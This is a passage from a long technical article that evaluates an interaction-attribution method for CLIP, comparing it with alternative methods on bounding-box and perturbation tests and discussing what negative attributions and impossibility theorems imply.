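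The same method can compare two captions or two images by using one encoder for both inputs. Two captions give a token-by-token table. Two images give a value for each of the 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of patches, and selecting a box in one image produces a heatmap on the other. In one example, Moeller and colleagues compare a caption about a hot dog on a table covered in confetti with one about a sausage in a bun surrounded by glitter. The captions share no content words, so a method that only matched repeated words would find almost nothing.

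When these comparisons use the cosine, they have the same problem as Siamese encoders. Both references are the same input, so the table's total can be far from the score.

### What the numbers add up to

With a photograph and a caption, how far the table's total is from the score depends on the model. Let *g*₀ and *h*₀ be the embeddings of the black image and the padding sequence. Write *g(a) = g*₀ *+ Δg* and *h(b) = h*₀ *+ Δh*, so that Δ*g* and Δ*h* are the changes the real inputs make. Multiplying out the score gives

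$$g(a)\cdot h(b) = g_0\cdot h_0 \;+\; \Delta g\cdot h_0 \;+\; g_0\cdot\Delta h \;+\; \Delta g\cdot\Delta h$$

The entries in the table sum to Δ*g* · Δ*h*, which equals the four-score difference Δ. They leave out the other three terms of the score. The term *g*₀ · *h*₀ is the score of the black image with the empty caption. Δ*g* · *h*₀ is how much the score changes when the photograph replaces the black image and the caption stays empty, and *g*₀ · Δ*h* is how much it changes when the caption replaces the empty one and the image stays black.

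Moeller and colleagues assume that every score involving a reference is approximately zero, which would make all three terms negligible. They call the resulting decomposition an approximation but report no measurements of the reference scores. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, which applies the method, likewise only describes the references as uninformative.

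These scores need not be zero. CLIP scales its embeddings to length one, so neither *g*₀ nor *h*₀ can be a zero vector, and their dot product is zero only if they are at right angles. Training doesn't push the scores toward zero either, because CLIP's training objective depends on how the scores in a batch compare with each other, and adding the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged. A model can therefore give every pair, including uninformative ones, a score well above zero.

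A black image may also match some captions quite well, such as "a starless night sky". The table would then understate the match between that caption and a real night photograph.

To see how much this could matter, take one photograph and two possible captions. All the numbers are again invented.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with caption (the score) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Black image with caption | 0.18 | 0.12 |
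| Photograph with padding | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Black image with padding, *g*₀ · *h*₀ | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Δ*g* · *h*₀ | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| *g*₀ · Δ*h* | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Δ*g* · Δ*h* (the table's total) | 0.14 | 0.18 |

For caption 1, the table's values add up to less than half of the score. A cell of 0.07 would be half of the table's total but less than a quarter of the score. The table's total is also larger for caption 2, even though CLIP scores caption 1 higher. This mismatch comes from *g*₀ · Δ*h*. Caption 1 scores higher than caption 2 even with a black image, and no word-patch pair in the table accounts for this.

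Which omitted terms matter depends on the task. If a user searches photographs with one caption, *g*₀ · *h*₀ and *g*₀ · Δ*h* are the same for every photograph, so they can't affect the ranking, but Δ*g* · *h*₀ can. If CLIP instead chooses among several captions for one photograph, as it does when it classifies images, then of the omitted terms only *g*₀ · Δ*h* varies. A comparison of two tables should therefore include the omitted terms that differ between them.

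Measuring the omitted terms takes even less computation per pair for a whole collection than for a single pair. A collection of 1,000 images and 1,000 captions has a million possible pairs but needs only 2,001 extra scores, one per image, one per caption and one for the two references. Researchers who read cells as shares of the score could easily include these terms.

The omission also makes the table's patch totals differ from an ordinary heatmap. With the caption fixed, integrated gradients at the same layer gives patch *p* the value *u*ₚ · *h(b)*. Adding up the patch's cells over all tokens gives *u*ₚ · (*h(b)* − *h*₀). The difference, *u*ₚ · *h*₀, measures how well the patch's share matches the empty caption. So a patch can be bright in the ordinary heatmap and dark in the summed table without any numerical error, because it raises the score for almost any caption. A main effect for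 each patch could account for this amount, and the method of Baniecki and colleagues includes such terms.

Comparisons within one table are safer, because the strongest patch for "white husky" stays the same whether or not the table's cells add up to the score. Using a different reference can still change which patch is strongest, since each cell measures a change from the black image and the padding sequence.

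### Why a position in the map is not strictly an input region

As in the sentence models, the vector at each position of a hidden layer also reflects its neighbours. In CLIP's text encoder, it can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. In the caption about the two dogs, the vector at "dog" can contain information from "black" and "white husky" but not from "running", and the vector at "white" can't contain any from "husky".

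If the token "dog" has a high value in the table for the patches that show the black dog, the match may depend partly on the colour. The value for "dog" would then include the colour's contribution, because the colour information is at that token's position by the second-last layer. The value for "black" measures only what its own position contributes at that layer, so a low value doesn't mean that CLIP didn't use the colour.

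Information mixes between patches in all directions, so a patch of snow next to the husky can carry information about the husky, and vice versa. If the map for "husky" extends beyond the animal, CLIP may be matching the word to the background, or the patches beside the animal may contain information about the husky. The map alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

An advantage of hidden features over pixels is that black regions can receive nonzero attributions. A black pixel is identical to the same pixel in the black reference image, so its attribution is exactly zero, even if it belongs to a black dog that the caption mentions. At the second-last layer, a black patch usually has a different vector from the corresponding reference patch because its surroundings are different. Its attribution can therefore be nonzero, although some of it reflects the neighbouring patches.

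The end marker and the class token complicate the table further. By this layer, the end marker already contains information from the whole caption, and the class token plays a similar role for the image. The class token's vector at the second-last layer feeds directly into its final vector, so much of the change in the image embedding may belong to the class token and not to any patch. The completeness sum includes both positions, but a 14 by 14 grid of patches has no cell for the class token. Without the class token's values, the remaining cells no longer add up even to Δ. Reporting the class token's total next to the map avoids this problem.

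Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate vectors are not strictly tied to the input at the same position, but their deletion test gives some evidence that the link is strong enough to be useful. They removed image patches in order of attribution and tracked how the score fell. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the area under the resulting curve was 16.33, against 20.47 when they removed patches in random order. A lower area means the score fell faster, so patches with high hidden-layer values tended to matter in the actual image. Because they left the captions unchanged, the test measures how much patches matter to the full caption, not how they pair with individual words.

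A cell's value also shouldn't be read as a prediction of how the score would change if someone edited the inputs. In the invented table, the cell for "white husky" and the husky's box has a value of 0.06. Painting over the husky wouldn't necessarily lower the score by 0.06, because it would also remove the box's match with other words and change the hidden vectors of patches elsewhere in the image. Moeller and colleagues urge caution about such counterfactual conclusions, citing a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that attribution methods have fundamental limits.

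## Does the map for a noun land on the named object?

Deleting patches shows whether an attribution map finds the regions that matter to a whole caption. Checking whether the map for "dog" falls on the dog requires photographs in which someone has already marked the dog's location. Moeller and colleagues used three datasets of such labeled photographs. They computed a map for each object's name in a caption and measured how well it matched the object's bounding box, a rectangle around the object. The same test can compare explanation methods or versions of CLIP.

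### The box test

COCO and Flickr30k contain everyday photographs with captions written by people. The captions in the third dataset, Hard Negative Captions (HNC), are generated from lists of the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Moeller and colleagues used a basic subject-predicate-object template for these captions to make them resemble those in the other two datasets.

Each box also needs a matching word in the caption. Flickr30k's annotators had already linked phrases to boxes, and HNC's captions contain the exact names of the object classes. For COCO, Moeller and colleagues used a dictionary of synonyms. They kept an object only if its box was larger than one patch and the picture contained no other object of the same class, since with three dogs it would be unclear which box the word "dog" should match. This left about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from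 Flickr30k and 500 from HNC.

CLIP receives the full caption each time. Summing the table's rows for the tokens that name the object gives one number per patch, and two measures compare these numbers with the box. Point Game Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the strongest patch lies inside the box. For each pair, Point Game Energy is the share of the map's positive attribution that lies inside the box. Moeller and colleagues summarize it by its median over all pairs.

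Take an invented map for the word "clock" on a picture of only nine patches, with the two patches inside the clock's box in bold:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.01 | **0.05** | 0.00 |
| Centre | 0.02 | **0.04** | −0.03 |
| Bottom | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

The positive values add up to 0.18, and 0.09 of that is inside the box, so the energy is 0.50. The strongest patch, at the bottom right, is outside the box, so this pair counts as a miss for accuracy. If that patch had a value of 0.03, the energy would be 0.60 and the pair would count as a hit. The negative values don't affect either measure.

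An energy of 0.50 is hard to judge without knowing the size of the box. A map that gave every patch the same positive value would have an energy of 2/9, or 0.22, because the box covers two of the nine patches. The same uninformative map would reach 0.50 if the box filled half the picture.

A method can score well without pairing the right word with the right region. In a photograph of one large dog on a lawn, a heatmap for the entire caption would probably fall on the dog too. Moeller and colleagues don't report how well whole-caption maps score on the boxes, which would have been a useful control. Baniecki and colleagues extended the pointing game to second-order explanations to provide a harder test, using pictures with several named objects.

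### Three simpler ways to fill the table

Moeller and colleagues compared Integrated Jacobians with three other methods that give a value to every patch-token pair. All three are simpler to describe, and each takes a different shortcut.

Interaction-CAM is the special case of Integrated Jacobians with a single step and references of zero, so it takes the derivatives of both encoders only at the actual inputs. With *x* and *y* for the hidden features of the image and the caption, its table is

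$$A_{ij} = x_i\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}\right)y_j$$

This is the endpoint calculation that gave a total of 7 instead of 5 in the worked example. Moeller and colleagues call a single step the worst possible approximation to the integrals. But Interaction-CAM differs from their method in both its references and its number of steps, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each difference matters.

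InteractionLIME doesn't look inside the encoders at all. It makes 1,000 altered copies of the image and caption, hiding each patch and each token with a probability of 30%. A hidden patch takes the average colour of the image, and a hidden token becomes a padding token. CLIP scores every copy, and the method then fits a simple formula to these scores:

$$\varphi = \sum_{p,t} W_{pt}\,z_p\,z_t + c$$

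Here *z*ₚ is 1 if patch *p* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and *z*ₜ is the same for token *t*. The predicted score φ is therefore a constant *c* plus the weights of all patch-token pairs in which both are visible. The fitting procedure adjusts *W* and *c* to reduce the squared difference between φ and CLIP's scores, and copies closer to the original count for more. The table of weights *W* is the explanation, but it explains the fitted formula, which may not resemble CLIP.

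InteractionLIME hides actual patches of the picture, so each weight belongs to a definite region, whereas a hidden-layer vector already contains information from its neighbours. But it needs a lot of data. With 196 patches and a 10-token caption, *W* has 1,960 entries, and 1,000 scores can't determine 1,960 unknowns. The formula also has no terms for single patches or tokens. If every token is hidden, it predicts the same score *c* for every image, but CLIP may score some images higher than others even with an empty caption. The weights in *W* have to absorb these differences.

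The last method, ITSM (short for Image-Text Similarity Map), needs neither gradients nor extra samples. CLIP ends with a projection that turns the class token's vector and the end marker's vector into the two embeddings. ITSM applies this projection to every patch and every token, then takes the dot product of each pair:

$$A_{pt} = (P_{\text{image}}\,x_p)\cdot(P_{\text{text}}\,y_t)$$

If words and regions simply added their own vectors to the embeddings, ITSM would give exactly the right table. During training, however, CLIP applies its projections only to the class token and the end marker, so they need not give sensible results for other positions. Moeller and colleagues tried ITSM both on the encoders' output vectors and on the second-to-last hidden layer, where they apply Integrated Jacobians.

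### How the methods compare on the boxes

For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the results are far apart. All figures are percentages.

| Method | COCO, median energy | COCO, accuracy | Flickr30k, median energy | Flickr30k, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 72.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 38.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 51.4 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 29.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
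| ITSM, output layer | 18.1 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 23.3 |

In about four out of five COCO pairs, the strongest patch in the Integrated Jacobians map lies inside the named object's box. In 35.7% of all COCO pairs, more than 80% of the positive attribution falls inside that box. Integrated Jacobians has a similar lead over the other methods on three OpenCLIP models that Moeller and colleagues had fine-tuned. For the model trained on LAION, for example, the median energy on COCO is about 71 with Integrated Jacobians and 32.5 with Interaction-CAM.

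Moeller and colleagues also compared the full distributions of energy values, not only their medians. They used a test of stochastic dominance, which checks whether one method has a larger share of pairs above every threshold. They allowed exceptions over 1% of the range, a much stricter limit than the 40% that Dror and colleagues suggested when they recommended the test for comparing neural networks. Integrated Jacobians still scored significantly higher.

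To judge the weaker methods, we need to know the size of the boxes. Moeller and colleagues don't report it, but InteractionLIME's results may allow a rough estimate. Its median energy barely changes between models, ranging from 27.9 to 28.8 over the four on COCO and from 25.7 to 25.8 on Flickr30k. The models differ, so we would expect more variation if its maps contained much information about the objects. The simplest explanation is that its image maps are close to noise and that these numbers are roughly the share of the picture that a typical box covers. In that case, chance on COCO is around 28%, so Interaction-CAM is moderately better than chance, hidden-layer ITSM is about equal to it, and output-layer ITSM is clearly worse.

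InteractionLIME might still work on images despite this result. Its developers had not released their code, so Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version and found that it needed a lot of tuning before the fit converged. A thousand samples may also be too few. The result does show that InteractionLIME is hard to use well at this setting.

The gap between Integrated Jacobians and Interaction-CAM is better evidence that the path matters. Both methods use the derivatives of the same encoders at the same layer, so the gap has to come from the averaging and the references.

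A few numbers in the preprint need checking against the published version. For the fine-tuned LAION model on Flickr30k, different tables give a median energy of 54.3, 54.6 or 56.3. Interaction-CAM's two Flickr30k figures are identical for this model and OpenAI's, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem comes close to changing the ranking of the methods.

### Deleting and inserting patches and words

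The boxes show where a person would look, which is not necessarily the region that most affects CLIP's score. Perturbation tests, such as the patch deletion test described earlier, avoid this problem because they use CLIP's own score. Moeller and colleagues also deleted the caption's tokens in order of attribution. In insertion tests, they added patches or tokens in the same order. If the attributions are accurate, the area under the score's curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

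These are the areas for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO:

| Ordering | Patch deletion (lower is better) | Patch insertion (higher is better) | Token deletion (lower is better) | Token insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
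| ITSM, output layer | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Random | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On the image side, only Integrated Jacobians clearly beats a random order. InteractionLIME, Interaction-CAM and hidden-layer ITSM are all within 3% of random. Output-layer ITSM is much worse than random in both directions, so the patches it ranks highest tend to matter less than average. That fits with how CLIP computes its score, which doesn't use the patches' output vectors.

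On the text side, InteractionLIME nearly matches Integrated Jacobians for this model and beats it for the fine-tuned LAION model. For the LAION model, InteractionLIME's area for token deletion is 4.05, compared with 4.32 for Integrated Jacobians and 7.52 for a random order. Its area for token insertion is 9.89, compared with 9.26 and 7.47. So someone who only wants to know which words of a caption matter might do better with InteractionLIME.

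Moeller and colleagues suspect that InteractionLIME does well on text because captions are short. A caption has about 10 tokens, so 1,000 samples provide about 100 per token, compared with only about 5 per image patch. InteractionLIME may also do well because it learns its weights from the scores of inputs with missing pieces, which are what the deletion test measures. This similarity would help once it had enough samples.

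Interaction-CAM's strongest patch falls inside the right box in 54.6% of COCO pairs, yet deleting patches in its order is no better than deleting them at random. This may be because the two tests use different parts of the table. The box test uses only the tokens for one noun, while the deletion test uses the whole caption, so errors at the other tokens would spoil the deletion order without affecting the noun's map.

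Moeller and colleagues mention the objection that all such tests produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. CLIP's score for a photograph with half its patches missing may depend on the picture's odd appearance as well as on the missing content. This objection doesn't apply to the box test, which uses intact photographs. Integrated Jacobians does best on both the box test and the image perturbation tests, and since the two have different weaknesses, the case for its image maps is fairly strong.

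### The same test applied to different models

The boxes can also be used to compare models, with the method held fixed. OpenCLIP's versions have the same architecture as OpenAI's but were trained on other collections of web images and captions (LAION, DFN, CommonPool and DataComp). MetaCLIP is another version with its own training data. Moeller and colleagues tested each model both as released and after fine-tuning it on COCO's training images.

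| Model (ViT-B/16) | Median energy before tuning | Median energy after tuning | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 |

Before tuning, OpenAI's model is more than 20 points ahead of every other model in median energy on COCO. On Flickr30k, it scores 64.4, and the LAION model, the best of the others, scores 38.2. On HNC, the two score 57.0 and 40.0. These models share an architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. OpenAI's other versions of CLIP also do well on COCO. One that cuts images into larger patches scores 63.5, and one that uses a convolutional network instead of a transformer scores 66.3.

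Fine-tuning continued CLIP's ordinary training for five epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 64 image-caption pairs. The training objective still compared only whole images with whole captions, without any bounding boxes. Even so, median energy rose by almost 22 points for the LAION model and almost 34 for the DataComp model. In one example, the original LAION model fails to match the word "clock" to the clock, and in another it gives the surfboard a negative value for the word "surfboard". After tuning, both maps clearly show the right object.

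The explanation method, photographs and boxes are the same before and after tuning, so the change in box scores is good evidence that the scores depend on the model and not just on the method. It is less certain what exactly improved in the model. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models generalize poorly beyond the kind of data they were first trained on, and that they seem to need explicit exposure to some object classes even after training on billions of pairs.

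However, a model trained on that much data has probably seen clocks, but it may rarely have seen captions like COCO's, which describe what is visible in a photograph. Text from the web may instead give a product name, a place or a joke. Tuning might then teach the model that every noun in a caption refers to something in the picture, rather than teach it what a clock looks like. One could test this by tuning a model on COCO captions that never mention clocks and checking whether its maps for "clock" improve anyway. Testing COCO-tuned models on Flickr30k would also help, but Moeller and colleagues tuned separate models for each dataset.

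The maps might also be more accurate for some models than for others. The terms of the score that the table omits could be larger for the OpenCLIP models, and tuning could change them. Moeller and colleagues ran the deletion tests on OpenAI's original model and the tuned LAION model. In both, Integrated Jacobians reduced the area for patch deletion by about a fifth compared with a random order, so its maps seem about equally reliable for these two. There is no such result for the untuned LAION model, which has the poor box scores.

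Some of the tuned models' figures also can't be right. The tuned DFN model has a reported median energy of 71.4, but 53.3% of its pairs are reported to have an energy above 80, which would put the median above 80 too. Perhaps some of the numbers labelled as medians are averages. The accuracy column doesn't have this problem, and accuracy also rises for every model.

### From sheep to snowboards

Results vary widely between objects, which an overall median doesn't show. Moeller and colleagues calculated the average energy for each of COCO's object classes in the untuned LAION model. Sheep have the highest average, 0.92, and bears and elephants are also near the top. Snowboards have the lowest, 0.07, and cell phones and baseball bats are close to that.

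Object size probably explains part of the difference between classes, so the energies don't simply rank how well the model knows each word. The test keeps only pictures with a single sheep, and a single sheep that a caption mentions is often a large part of the picture. A snowboard is thin and a cell phone is small. Suppose, with invented box sizes, that the sheep's box covers 60% of the patches and the snowboard's box 3%. A map with the same value everywhere would then have an energy of 0.60 for the sheep and 0.03 for the snowboard. The sheep's 0.92 would be about one and a half times chance and the snowboard's 0.07 more than twice chance, so the snowboard's map would be the more concentrated of the two. Dividing each energy by the box's share of the picture could therefore change the order of the classes considerably.

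Most classes improved after tuning. Object size cannot explain the changes, because the boxes stayed the same. To compare the gains, Moeller and colleagues divided the change in each class's average by the spread of its values. Horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks improved most by this measure. The team found similar patterns in other OpenCLIP models. Horses and airplanes are easy to see, so the untuned model's low scores for them probably reflect something about the model, such as a tendency to match "airplane" to the sky or the runway as well.

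### What a low score can mean

To find out what goes wrong, Moeller and colleagues took the COCO pairs with an energy below 0.2 for the LAION, OpenAI and DFN models, about 200 pairs for each, and sorted them by eye. They found five types of failure:

- The picture shows a familiar scene, such as a bathroom, an office or a baseball field, whose objects usually appear together.
- The attribution spills slightly over the edge of the box.
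- Something covers the object, or only part of it is visible.
- The model takes a different object for the named one.
- The scene is difficult or unusual.

Familiar scenes account for about half of the failures in all three models. Moeller and colleagues regard the spillover cases as only slight disagreements with the annotators. They say that covered objects, real misidentifications and unusual scenes make up a small fraction.

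The spillover cases are a problem with the box more than with the model. A box fits tightly around an object, while a patch is 16 pixels wide and its hidden vector contains information from its surroundings. The map for a small object can therefore be fairly good and still have most of its energy in the patches next to the object.

The familiar scenes are harder to interpret. If the map for "racket" covers the tennis court, CLIP may be matching the word to the court. Training only requires it to match captions to pictures, and if rackets and courts nearly always appear together, the court is good evidence for a caption that mentions a racket. Moeller and colleagues suggest that the training objective may not be enough to make the model tell such objects apart. If CLIP does match the word to the court, the map is correct and the low score reflects what CLIP learned. But the map could also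 be wrong, because patches of the court may contain information about the racket, as with the snow next to the husky.

A box can't distinguish between these two cases because it only records where the racket is, but changing the inputs could. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph and a caption that mentions the racket a score of 0.30, and covering the court lowers it to 0.24. Some of that drop may come from other words, such as "tennis", so the next step is to repeat the comparison with "racket" removed from the caption. If covering the court now lowers the score only from 0.27 to 0.25, the drop is 0.06 with the word and 0.02 without it. The 0.04 difference depends on the word and the court together, which would support the map. If the drop were the same with and without the word, the map would probably be misplaced.

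This check needs only four scores per pair, so it would be easy to run on a few hundred failures. It has the same weakness as the deletion tests, since a photograph with its tennis court painted over is an unusual picture. Replacing the court with a plausible lawn would be better but would take more work.

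## Wrong and competing objects: what negative attributions mean

The two Point Game measures ignore negative values, but Integrated Jacobians often produces them between a word and an object that the word doesn't name. Moeller and colleagues conclude from two experiments that CLIP can penalize such mismatches. Given their results, a negative value is good evidence of a mismatch. It is less clearly evidence of a penalty, because the choice of reference or the division by embedding length could also produce it.

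### Two objects in one photograph

For the first experiment, Moeller and colleagues chose COCO photographs with at least two classes of object and only one object of each class. For a photograph of a dog and a frisbee, the attribution matrix gives four sums. Two pair a noun with its own object's box. The other two, which they call cross-attributions, pair "dog" with the frisbee's box and "frisbee" with the dog's box.

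A noun's attribution to its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. Cross-attributions were negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. The paper doesn't name the model behind these figures.

A negative sum is therefore more informative than a positive one. With equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs, about 96% of the negative sums belong to mismatched pairs, but only about 74% of the positive sums belong to matching ones. These percentages don't depend on how large the sums are, so a sum of −0.001 counts as much as one of −0.05.

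About a third of the cross-attributions were not negative. Moeller and colleagues often saw positive ones in the kind of familiar scene that also caused about half of the failures in the box test. They suggest that extra training examples, possibly synthetic, could help CLIP tell apart the objects in such scenes.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It splits an embedding into parts for the object, its context and the two together, and argues that CLIP's training enlarges the joint part when the object and context appear together unusually often. If "racket" matches a joint part for rackets and courts, Integrated Jacobians would divide that match between the racket's patches and the court's. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on these cross-attributions.

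Overlapping boxes may explain some of the positive values too. If a woman holds a racket, her box probably covers part of it, so the sum for "racket" over her box includes some of the racket's patches. Moeller and colleagues don't mention excluding such cases. Recounting the signs using only patches that fall in a single box would show how much the overlap matters.

### A caption with one wrong object

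The second experiment changes only the caption. Moeller and colleagues compared a true caption with a hard negative, a plausible caption made false by changing one element. Unlike a photograph with missing patches, a hard negative is an ordinary input for CLIP.

They adapted a procedure from *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023), where it was used to train models to notice small errors. The procedure starts from a scene graph, which lists a picture's objects with their attributes, positions and relations. A program fills in a template to make a true caption, then fills it in again with one element replaced.

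The replacement has to be wrong but plausible. Dönmez and colleagues take it from the same scene and use look-up tables to exclude nonsense, such as a girl eating a table. They also check the objects' boxes, because a scene graph may omit a relation that is visible in the picture, so a caption meant to be false could be true. Other filters remove ambiguous captions, such as one about a sheep to the right of another sheep.

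In one of their examples, the true caption places some jars to the left of a white door, and the false one replaces "door" with "table". The test of Moeller and colleagues compares two attributions, one between "door" and the door's box using the true caption, and one between "table" and the same box using the false caption. If the values were 0.05 and 0.01 (invented numbers), the attribution would have fallen by 0.04.

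Moeller and colleagues ran this test on generated HNC captions and on a small set of COCO captions that they edited by hand.

| | COCO, hand-made | HNC, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Attribution to the object's box falls | 95.2% | 74.1% |

The paper describes the COCO set as 100 image-caption pairs, but 95.2% can't be a share of exactly 100, so the count must have been slightly different. The lower HNC figures may partly reflect the replacements. If the picture also contains a table, "table" can match it and offset some of the lost match with the door. The paper doesn't specify whether its simplified version still draws replacements from the same scene.

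These results show that CLIP usually scores the true caption above a false one, which is easier than recognizing a false caption on its own. Dönmez and colleagues tested the harder task with two models that process images and text jointly, on hand-written captions whose errors also included wrong attributes, counts and relations. Before training on HNC, both models classified 48.3% of the captions correctly, about the same as guessing. After training, they reached 66.4% and 67.9%.

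The hard negative results also provide less evidence about negative values than the first experiment does, because a fall from 0.05 to 0.01 counts as a success even though both values are positive. To support the claim of a penalty, we would need to know how often the wrong noun's attribution to the box is below zero, but Moeller and colleagues report only the change.

The swapped word also accounts for only part of the change in score. All tokens feed into one caption embedding, so replacing "door" can change what "jars" and "left" contribute. Suppose the score falls by 0.05. The cell for the swapped noun and the door's box might account for 0.02, other cells for another 0.02, and the match between the new caption and the black reference image for the last 0.01. Moeller and colleagues report how often the score and the cell fall, but not how much of the score's fall comes from the cell.

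A useful control would replace the noun with another correct one, such as "dog" with "puppy". If the score and the attribution also fell in most of these pairs, unusual wording would explain part of the result.

### Another method finds the wrong word

*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence that low attributions indicate mismatches. Its method gives one value to each word, not to each word-region pair. It multiplies the text encoder's attention weights by the gradients of the score with respect to them, and averages the results over the last three layers. Earlier methods of this type set negative values to zero, but this one keeps them. It has no reference input, so a poorly chosen reference can't cause its negative values.

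They tested it on FOIL, a collection of COCO captions in which one noun is replaced with a similar one. In one example, the method marks "snowboard" as the wrong word in a caption about a man going down a snowy slope. Choosing the word with the lowest value, without using other captions or object labels, found the wrong noun in 73.2% of captions with a small CLIP model and 83.6% with a larger one. ALOHa, an earlier method that uses reference captions, found 40.0%.

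The results are much worse for mistakes that captioning models actually make. On 400 such captions with human annotations, the two CLIP models found a wrong word in 19.3% and 34.8% of cases. Nam and colleagues also used part of FOIL's training set to choose their settings, which may have improved their results on FOIL.

The wrong noun can have the lowest value without that value being negative. A method that gave it 0.01 and every other word 0.05 would score perfectly on this test. So the FOIL results support reading a low value as a sign of a mismatch, but they don't show that zero separates a match from a penalty.

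### How a value becomes negative

With Integrated Jacobians, the position of zero depends on the references. A simple case is an encoder that only adds up its regions' vectors. Each cell is then the region's match with the word minus the match of the reference patch in the same place. Suppose the dog region matches "dog" with a value of 0.60 and a surfboard region matches it with 0.10. Black and grey reference patches might give these results:

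| Reference patch and its match with "dog" | Dog region | Surfboard region |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Grey, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The photograph, the word and the model are the same in both rows, but the sign for the surfboard changes. This pattern resembles the COCO result. The match between an object and its own word is usually strong enough to stay positive with either reference, but a weak match between a word and the wrong object can easily become negative.

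Negative values can also arise when the references are ideal, because CLIP divides each embedding by its length. Suppose an image shows a dog and a frisbee, and its caption names both. Before the division, the image vector is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the caption vector is (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first entry represents dogs and the second frisbees. The references contain neither object. The black image has the vector (0, 0, 1, 0), and the padding sequence has (0, 0, 0, 1).

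Every score with a reference is zero, so the table adds up to the score, which is 2/3. Without the division, the two cross-attributions would be zero, since dogs and frisbees use separate entries. With it, Integrated Jacobians gives:

| | Dog region | Frisbee region |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.495 | −0.162 |
| "frisbee" | −0.162 | 0.495 |

The word "dog" makes the caption vector longer, so dividing by its length shrinks the entry for frisbees and weakens the caption's match with the frisbee region. The negative value describes a real effect on the score, but both words are correct. The effect comes from scaling the vector to a fixed length, not from the model representing a frisbee as evidence against a dog.

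Nor would the score rise if the frisbee disappeared. It would fall from 0.667 to 0.408, because the region also matches "frisbee".

A model may also use one feature to correct another. Suppose one input contains a signal plus noise, a second contains only the noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second input gets a negative attribution whenever the noise is positive, although it is unrelated to the prediction target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists integrated gradients among the methods that give them nonzero values. In a photograph, a patch of bright sky might help CLIP correct for the lighting and get a negative value for "dog" without being a mismatch.

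### What the impossibility results prove

Better references would not remove every problem with interpreting attributions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that attributions from complete and linear methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, if the class of models is sufficiently varied. Neural networks easily meet this condition. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

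A feature's attribution doesn't determine how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2. The first model's output always equals its input. The second model's output rises from 0 to 3 as the input goes from 0 to 1.5, then falls, passing through 2 when the input is 2. Both outputs go from 0 at the reference to 2 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 in both models. But a slight increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

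Anyone who sees only the attribution must give the same answer for both models. Predicting that the output will rise whenever the attribution is positive is right for the first model but wrong for the second. Changing the rule or adding a random choice can reduce the error on one model only by increasing it on the other.

In this example, the attribution correctly measures the effect of replacing the input with the reference, which lowers either model's output by 2. But replacing the input with 1.5 lowers the first model's output to 1.5 and raises the second's to 3. The choice of replacement matters for photographs because someone who asks what would happen without the frisbee probably imagines grass in its place, not a black patch.

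The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* cover single features and groups of features, not pairs from two inputs. They are still relevant to Integrated Jacobians, because the map for a fixed noun is an ordinary integrated-gradients map. It splits the change in the dot product of the image embedding and the noun's vector *v*ₜ among the patches. The one-feature example also extends to pairs. Multiplying each model's output by a caption feature that is 0 in the reference and 1 in the caption makes the table's single cell 2 for both models, but they still react in opposite ways to a slightly larger image feature.

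These proofs show what can happen in some models, not how often it happens in CLIP. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit and notes that its proof needs only very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions with many linear pieces. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. Summing a table over a box doesn't by itself produce such a group attribution, because the method has already divided the credit among single patches.

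Moeller and colleagues accept that their attributions are not guaranteed to be "robust and faithful explanations". They defend the maps on the empirical grounds that they usually find the right objects and respond to wrong nouns. This is good support for using the maps to find correspondences and likely errors, but weaker support for the claim about penalties, which depends on what the negative values mean.

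### Separating a penalty from an artefact

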